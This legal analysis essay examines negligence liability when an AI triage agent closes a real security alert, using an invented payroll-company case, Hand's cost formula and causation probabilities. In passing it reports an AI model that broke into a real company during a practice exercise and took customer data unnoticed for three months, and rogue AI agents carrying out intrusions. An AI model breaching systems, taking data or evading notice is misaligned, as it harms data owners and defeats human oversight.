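### How a voluntary standard becomes evidence

Nobody can be fined simply for ignoring a voluntary standard, but an expert witness in a negligence case can use one to show what a careful organisation would have done. The expert explains what the standard recommends and how widely similar organisations follow it, then compares it with the defendant's records. The defendant may reply that the standard is for larger organisations, or that its own method was just as good. The judge or jury decides how much weight to give the standard.

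Following common practice helps a defendant but does not guarantee success. In the leading American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Most tug operators did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

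By that reasoning, an organisation might be careless if it relied on a few exhausted analysts when affordable software would have examined every alert. It might also be careless if it let software close alerts and never checked a sample, even if its competitors did not check either.

Breaking a binding law is usually stronger evidence of negligence. In many US states it can establish breach (negligence per se), provided that the law was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. The banks made such an argument against Target under Minnesota's card data law. The argument works best when the law sets a precise rule. If a law requires a "timely" response, the court still has to decide what response time would have been reasonable, much as it would in an ordinary negligence case.

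Some laws give voluntary standards a direct legal effect. Ohio gives businesses a defence to certain negligence claims over data breaches if their written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework such as NIST's. Connecticut's similar law protects them only from punitive damages. To use the Ohio defence, a company has to show that it followed its written programme, so having policies would not excuse it for leaving alerts unread.

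Similarly, suppliers that follow the EU's official technical standards for high-risk AI are presumed to comply with the AI Act, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, explains. The Act excludes most intrusion detection, so suppliers of intrusion detection will rarely need that presumption. A claimant could still cite Article 14 as a model of good oversight, but the defendant would answer that lawmakers chose not to apply it to security software.

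An organisation's own documents are often more damaging to it than any published standard, because they are more precise. It is easy to prove that a company missed its own response target, as Capita did, but difficult to prove that it failed to analyse suspicious events adequately. DORA requires financial firms to set such targets, and the NIS2 regulation requires organisations to record why they accepted a risk. A company can't avoid creating this evidence by writing nothing down, because failing to keep the records would itself breach the rules.

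### Which texts set a number

None of these texts sets a maximum miss rate for software or people, the number of analysts an organisation needs for a given number of alerts, or the time an analyst should spend on each one. The NIS2 regulation comes closest to setting a staffing level by requiring at least one person to report directly to management on security, but that person does not have to read alerts.

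There are good reasons not to set a fixed ratio of analysts to alerts or a fixed miss rate. The ratio would reward an organisation for switching off noisy detection rules, and the miss rate would be almost impossible to check because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed. Lawmakers could more easily require organisations to measure and report what they can count, such as the share of closed alerts that a person has read. The laws and standards cover this only through general duties to test and review.

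| Text | Who must follow it | Staffing | Review or response time | If an organisation breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI, from December 2027 at the earliest | Competent people with authority and support | None | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| NIS2 and Regulation 2024/2690 | Essential and important entities, with detailed rules for some digital businesses | "Necessary staff", one of whom reports to management | "Timely" | Fines, with a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential entities, and possible liability for managers |
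| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | "Sufficient resources" | A target each firm sets, covering nights and weekends | Penalties set by each country |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Almost anyone handling personal data | None | None | Fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, and compensation claims |
| NIST framework and incident guide | Federal agencies, and others by choice | Adequate resources | None | Possible evidence of negligence |
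| New York's financial rules | Financial firms licensed by the state | Enough qualified staff | None | State penalties |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose it | None | None | Possible loss of certification |
| PCI DSS | Businesses handling card payments, usually by contract | Someone available at all hours | Log review every day, using automated tools | Penalties under the contract |

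## A negligence claim over an alert closed by AI, worked through

A court hearing a negligence claim over a closed alert would have no fixed number to apply, so it would have to decide how much human review was reasonable. By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on a claim that an AI system had wrongly closed a real alert. In *AI Governance in the SOC*, Camilotti describes the first high-profile case of this kind as still to come.

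In the most similar lawsuit, the media company MeetingTV sued the security firm Koi in March 2026, alleging that an AI error had led Koi to falsely name MeetingTV as part of a hostile network, according to OODA Loop's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*.

Ordinary negligence claims over stolen data are common, and their results vary. A Florida judge let one proceed against the education company Kaplan (Law360's *EdTech Provider Kaplan Must Face Trimmed Data Breach Suit*). A Michigan judge rejected another because the patients' main complaint was an increase in spam calls (Law360's *Healthcare Analytics Co. Beats Data Breach Suit, For Good*).

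An invented case can show how a claim over a closed alert might go. All the figures in it are illustrative.

### The invented case

A payroll company pays an outside monitor to watch its alerts, and the monitor uses a supplier's AI agent for triage. At 3 a.m. on a Saturday, an alert flags the use of an administrator's account from an unfamiliar computer. The agent searches the wrong log for related activity, finds nothing and closes the alert as routine maintenance. The monitor's night analyst never sees it. The payroll company's head of security approved automatic closing a year ago, and nobody at the payroll company or the monitor reviews closed alerts. At 3 a.m. on Monday, the intruder copies customers' bank details, and thieves use them to steal $20 million.

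The customers sue the payroll company. Assume that it owed them a duty of care and that they can recover purely financial losses, though such a claim can fail on either point before a court considers the alerts. They still have to prove breach and causation.

They argue that the company should have had an analyst on duty seven days a week to read the 40 or so closed alerts that concern administrator accounts and important servers. At ten minutes each, that is just under seven hours' work a day. Allowing for leave, this would take about 1.6 full-time people and cost $250,000 a year.

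### Weighing the cost of a reviewer

American courts often weigh precautions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). In that case, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

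A reviewer would prevent only some thefts, so P here is the amount by which a reviewer reduces the probability of theft. Suppose the company has a 5% chance each year of a $20 million theft through a wrongly closed alert.

| Yearly risk with a reviewer | Reduction in risk | Expected saving per year | Cost per year | Leaving out the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 percentage points | $400,000 | $250,000 | Looks careless |
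| 4% | 1 percentage point | $200,000 | $250,000 | Does not look careless |

The two sides break even at 1.25 points. The two rows differ by one theft in a hundred years, so the company could never tell from its own history which is right. A clean record may also be misleading. *When AI agents go rogue and breach security* (Martin, 2026) describes an AI model that broke into a real company during a practice exercise and took customer data. Neither the company nor the laboratory running the exercise noticed for three months.

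The customers' expert would therefore have to estimate the risk from its components. If the agent wrongly closes five real alerts of this kind a year, and one in a hundred leads to a large theft, the yearly risk is about 5%. A reviewer who stops 40% of those thefts lowers the risk by two percentage points, while one who stops 20% lowers it by only one. The parties' dispute about breach would then be about how effective the reviewer would have been.

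The loss in the negligence formula includes other people's losses, here the customers' $20 million. If such a theft would cost the payroll company itself only $5 million, cutting the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points would save it an average of $100,000 a year, and saving the reviewer's salary instead would make business sense.

Hand held only that the barge should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night, when custom might decide the question. The payroll company could use this to defend having nobody read the alert at 3 a.m., but the customers need only show that somebody should have read it by Saturday afternoon.

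Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, thinks the formula works badly for AI because the burden of checking the AI's output is hard to define. If a hospital buys software to find tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor can't check its findings, however much the hospital spends. The objection is good in that case but weak here, because an analyst can read an alert and phone the administrator. The company knows what an analyst costs, so the uncertain part of the calculation is the benefit of the check.

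### If no competitor reviews closed alerts

The payroll company might call witnesses to say that similar firms let AI close alerts and never look at them again. Hand (1932) rejected that kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugs without working radios.

But he had no settled custom to overrule, since one tug line supplied radios and the others left that to their crews. He could therefore say that the firms with radios "were right, and the others too slack". Radios were also cheap and reasonably reliable. The customers' case would be stronger if they could find a few similar companies that review closed alerts, and weaker if the review would cost the company a large part of its profits.

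Courts have occasionally gone further. A Washington court held eye doctors negligent for following their profession's practice of not routinely testing patients under 40 for glaucoma. Vermont's supreme court has cited that case alongside the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

### The opposite claim: failing to use AI

*The T.J. Hooper* also supports a claim against a company that has no AI. Suppose the payroll company's analysts leave half of its alerts unread, which gives it an 8% yearly risk of the $20 million theft. Triage software costing $300,000 a year would cut the risk to 5%. That would reduce the expected loss by $600,000 a year, so refusing to buy the software looks careless. Once the company has the software, a reviewer who cuts the risk from 5% to 3% is also worth paying for.

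Causation may be easier to prove against a company that did not use AI, because an expert can run AI software on the original alert many times. The expert must use a version that was on sale at the time, since a newer one might catch an attack that the older one would have missed.

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes judging an AI system against everyone who does the same work, human or machine. An AI would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than people and AI systems do on average. For example, if people handle 60% of alerts and miss 25% of attacks, and AI handles the rest and misses 15%, the average miss rate is 21%. An AI that missed 18% would pass, but the test would become stricter as AI improved and took on more of the work.

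This is a proposal, not current law. It would be easier to apply to cars, whose accidents people notice, than to security software, because nobody knows how many attacks go undetected. It is also based on the AI's overall record, and a good record would not rebut the customers' complaint that the company should have had someone check this alert.

### Whether anyone could foresee the mistake

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) predicts that people injured by AI mistakes will regularly lose negligence cases. He starts from the principle that nobody is careless for failing to prevent something that no amount of care could have prevented. AI is often useful because it finds patterns that people can't, so its users may have no way to tell a mistake from a discovery. Selbst argues that if it was reasonable to use the AI, a court can't blame the user for missing an error that no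 person could have detected.

One of his examples is software that learns what normal network traffic looks like. If an intruder is already inside the network while it is learning, the software will treat the intruder's activity as normal, and no IT worker can tell from the output that anything is wrong.

That is a serious problem for claims about alerts that the software never raised, but it matters much less once an alert exists. The payroll company's reviewer would not need to understand the agent's reasoning, because the alert names an account and a computer, and the administrator can say whether the login was genuine. Choosing to close alerts without review is also separate from choosing to use AI, so a court can find the first choice careless even if it finds the second sensible.

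Selbst accepts that some AI errors are detectable and that users may learn to recognise patterns in them. Hospital staff learned to do this with an AI that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A security team could too, but only if somebody looked for wrongly closed alerts and recorded them. Selbst doubts that users will learn quickly enough without laws requiring AI to be more transparent, because companies keep their systems secret and change them often.

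Other writers think existing law is adequate. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, finds that AI fits traditional liability law better than most people assume. MacKenzie (2025), a retired judge, also suggests in *AI Tort Liability* that entirely new rules may be unnecessary. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that calling AI "autonomous" and "unpredictable" is misleading, because the harm comes from how people apply it. She thinks the real difficulty is that so many people contribute to the result. The invented case supports her point, since at least three firms contributed to the closure and none of their decisions was mysterious.

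The payroll company might still argue that nobody could have foreseen this error. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) answers this kind of argument with a 1949 case in which a worker was cleaning a machine with petrol near an open flame. A rat soaked in petrol ran to the flame, caught fire and ran back, causing a fatal explosion. The employer was liable because fire was a foreseeable danger, even though nobody could have predicted the rat. Likewise, the company only needed to foresee that the agent would sometimes close a real alert, not that it would search the wrong log. The company would struggle to deny foreseeing this if its engineers had agreed on an acceptable miss rate.

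Internal documents could prove this. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts already accept a company's safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of what it knew or could foresee. The paper also proposes treating the design of human oversight as evidence of whether an AI developer took reasonable care.

Several lawyers went further in 2026, but they mostly wrote about AI that causes harm by acting in unexpected ways. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat such behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. According to Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere*, people will probably see attacks by AI agents as foreseeable risks after the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which California calls "entirely foreseeable" in its lawsuit. If so, a payroll company would find it harder to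 claim it had no reason to expect a fast and persistent intruder.

Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that AI is opaque largely because developers choose accuracy and efficiency over clarity. Abungu therefore proposes that courts make it easier for claimants to establish a duty of care, but examine the facts closely when deciding breach and causation. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help customers who lost money.

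Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises a broader doubt about whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the risk. Negligence law has never compensated everyone who is harmed, and someone hit by a careful driver may also get nothing. But leaving some victims uncompensated becomes harder to accept if careful use of AI still causes a large share of the losses.

### Whether a reviewer would have stopped the theft

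Suppose the customers prove breach. They must also show that the review would probably have prevented their loss, which in a civil case means a likelihood of more than 50%, as Lawfare, a legal website, explains. Their expert estimates that a reviewer had a 90% chance of seeing the alert. A reviewer who saw it had a 70% chance of recognising an attack, and one who recognised the attack had a 70% chance of getting the intruder out in time. The chance of all three is

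0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 44%.

On these figures the customers lose, even though each step was likely to succeed.

The same 44% also justifies hiring the reviewer. A reviewer who stops 44% of thefts cuts a 5% yearly risk by 2.2 points. That reduction is worth about $440,000 a year, and the reviewer costs $250,000. The company was careless not to have one, but the customers can't recover damages. If every case had these odds, the company could go without a reviewer every year and never pay damages for it.

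Better evidence about this particular alert could change the result. The table shows how far each kind would raise the total.

| Evidence | Sees the alert | Recognises the attack | Acts in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's first estimate | 90% | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Logs prove the alert would have been on Saturday's list | 100% | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Analysts recognise the alert in a replay | 90% | 85% | 70% | 54% |
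| Records show the team usually responds quickly | 90% | 70% | 90% | 57% |
| All three | 100% | 85% | 90% | 77% |

Proving that the reviewer would certainly have seen the alert isn't enough by itself. A smaller improvement at either later step is.

The logs should contain the original alert, the agent's searches and the time of each of the intruder's actions. *The 3 a.m. Question*, a marketing article from D3 Security about almost the same situation, recommends recording every query, piece of evidence and judgement as the AI works. D3 sells a product that does this, but the advice is sensible because nobody can reliably reconstruct an investigation from memory months later. The record could also hurt the company that keeps it.

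In a replay, analysts who know nothing about the case work through a realistic queue that includes the alert. If 17 of 20 recognise it, the measured rate is 85%, but with so few analysts the true rate could plausibly be as low as 62%. That would bring the total back down to 39%. A court may accept the 85% as the best available estimate, but the company's expert would certainly mention the 62%.

The result also depends on whether the analysts see that the AI closed the alert. Using Bono's phishing results for the second step (83% without the AI's verdict, 54% with it) gives totals of 52% and 34%, so the design of the replay could decide the case. The fairest design copies the review a careful company would have used.

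The customers can also argue that the 70% is too low because it reflects attacks that reviewers missed through carelessness. The company should not be able to defend itself by assuming that its reviewer would have been careless. If careful reviewers recognise 80% of such attacks, the total is just over 50%.

### Avoiding hindsight

Everyone in court knows that the alert was real, which makes the attack look more obvious than it was on Saturday morning. *The T.J. Hooper* shows how a court can find better evidence. Four other tows sheltered from the same storm, and three of their masters testified or acted on the morning forecast before anyone knew how bad the weather would be. Hand remarked that courts seldom have such evidence from impartial experts, "formed in the very circumstances".

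They had heard a milder forecast than the evening one, which the two tugs missed, so a master who heard the evening forecast had even more reason to shelter.

Hand was more cautious about what the tugs' own masters said afterwards. One said he would have turned back, but Hand gave his answer less weight because the questioner had described the forecast as a "storm warning". A lawyer makes the same mistake by calling the alert an "attack" when asking an analyst what they would have done about it.

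The closest equivalent in the invented case would be another of the monitor's customers that received a similar alert the same weekend and had a person check it. If that person phoned the administrator and disconnected the computer by noon, the payroll customers would have evidence that hindsight could not have affected.

The court would also have to separate the losses. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand found that the attendant could not have prevented the collision, because the men handling the ropes would have ignored him. But he would have noticed the leak and called for help, and two nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat. His absence therefore caused the sinking but not the collision. Similarly, a reviewer on Saturday could not have stopped the intruder from getting in at 3 a.m. or copying a few passwords in the next hour, but might have stopped Monday's theft.

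### Paying for a lost chance

Many US states relax the 50% rule for patients. If a doctor's careless delay reduces a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 10%, the family may recover for the lost chance, although the patient would probably have died anyway. If a court applied this approach to the payroll company, the customers would recover 44% of $20 million, or $8.8 million.

It would also give the company a reason to hire the reviewer. With a 5% yearly risk, the company would pay an average of about $440,000 a year in damages without the review, which is more than the reviewer costs.

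But courts have mostly confined the idea to medical negligence, and the customers could not count on a judge to extend it, partly because almost any extra precaution might have had some chance of stopping a theft. Companies could then face a claim after every intrusion. The customers would do better to spend their money on the replay.

### Dividing the responsibility

The payroll company is the easiest target for a negligence claim because it held the data, approved auto-closing and could have paid for a reviewer. Hiring the monitor doesn't excuse it from deciding what to do about closed alerts.

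The monitoring firm ran the agent and probably knew more about the agent's mistakes than the payroll company did. Its responsibility depends largely on what it promised and what it told its client. It would deserve much of the blame if it had found wrongly closed alerts at other customers and not disclosed them, but much less if the payroll company had refused to pay for a daily review it offered. The payroll company's customers might be able to sue both firms. In August 2026 a Pennsylvania judge let most of a data breach case proceed against both a health system and its IT vendor, according to Law360's *Data Breach Case Against Allegheny Health Mostly Advances*.

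The case against the supplier is that its agent treated an empty search as a sign that the activity was harmless, a weakness researchers had already found in similar agents. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) would leave cases where AI is purely a tool to the ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings, and separately treats cases where an AI drifts from its user's plan. This agent looks more like a tool, since its users had told it to close alerts. If they had told it only to rank alerts, closing one would have departed from their plan.

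Htin argues that a developer can often prevent harm more cheaply than its customers can by each checking the product. This is persuasive for the faulty search, which the supplier could fix once for everybody, but less so for the missing review, because the supplier doesn't employ the payroll company's staff or know its administrators. Selbst warns that moving all liability to manufacturers would let users escape their duty of care by "buying a fancier computer".

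In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend the duty of care to some economic losses when an AI model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Helping to steal the bank details might qualify, but misjudging an alert probably would not.

Suppose the court considers the payroll company 50% to blame, the monitor 30% and the supplier 20%. Their shares of the $20 million would be $10 million, $6 million and $4 million. But if the customers can recover only from the payroll company, it may have to pay them the full $20 million and try to get $10 million back from the other two. If its contract with the monitor caps damages at $300,000 and it has no claim against the supplier, it ends up paying $19.7 million. *Humans Outside the Loop* criticises contract limits for distancing the organisations that create AI products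 from the harm they cause, and proposes moving liability away from the people who supervise the AI.

Executives are less likely to pay the customers personally, but their decisions would be central to the case against the company. Camilotti describes boards that think the head of security is responsible for the AI's mistakes, and heads of security who think the lawyers have dealt with those mistakes in the supplier's contract. If the head of security had asked for $250,000 for a reviewer and the board had refused without considering the risk, the board would be more to blame. A head of security who had hidden the agent's mistakes from the board would be in a much worse position.

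The night analyst did nothing wrong in this version, because they never received the alert. Even an analyst who had approved the closure after a ten-second glance would rarely have to pay damages, because employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. The analyst might still lose their job. Selbst cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, while Uber settled with the victim's family. The driver had been watching a television programme, so the charge had some basis, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly. A monitoring company that asks one analyst to approve hundreds of closures a night gives that analyst a similar job.
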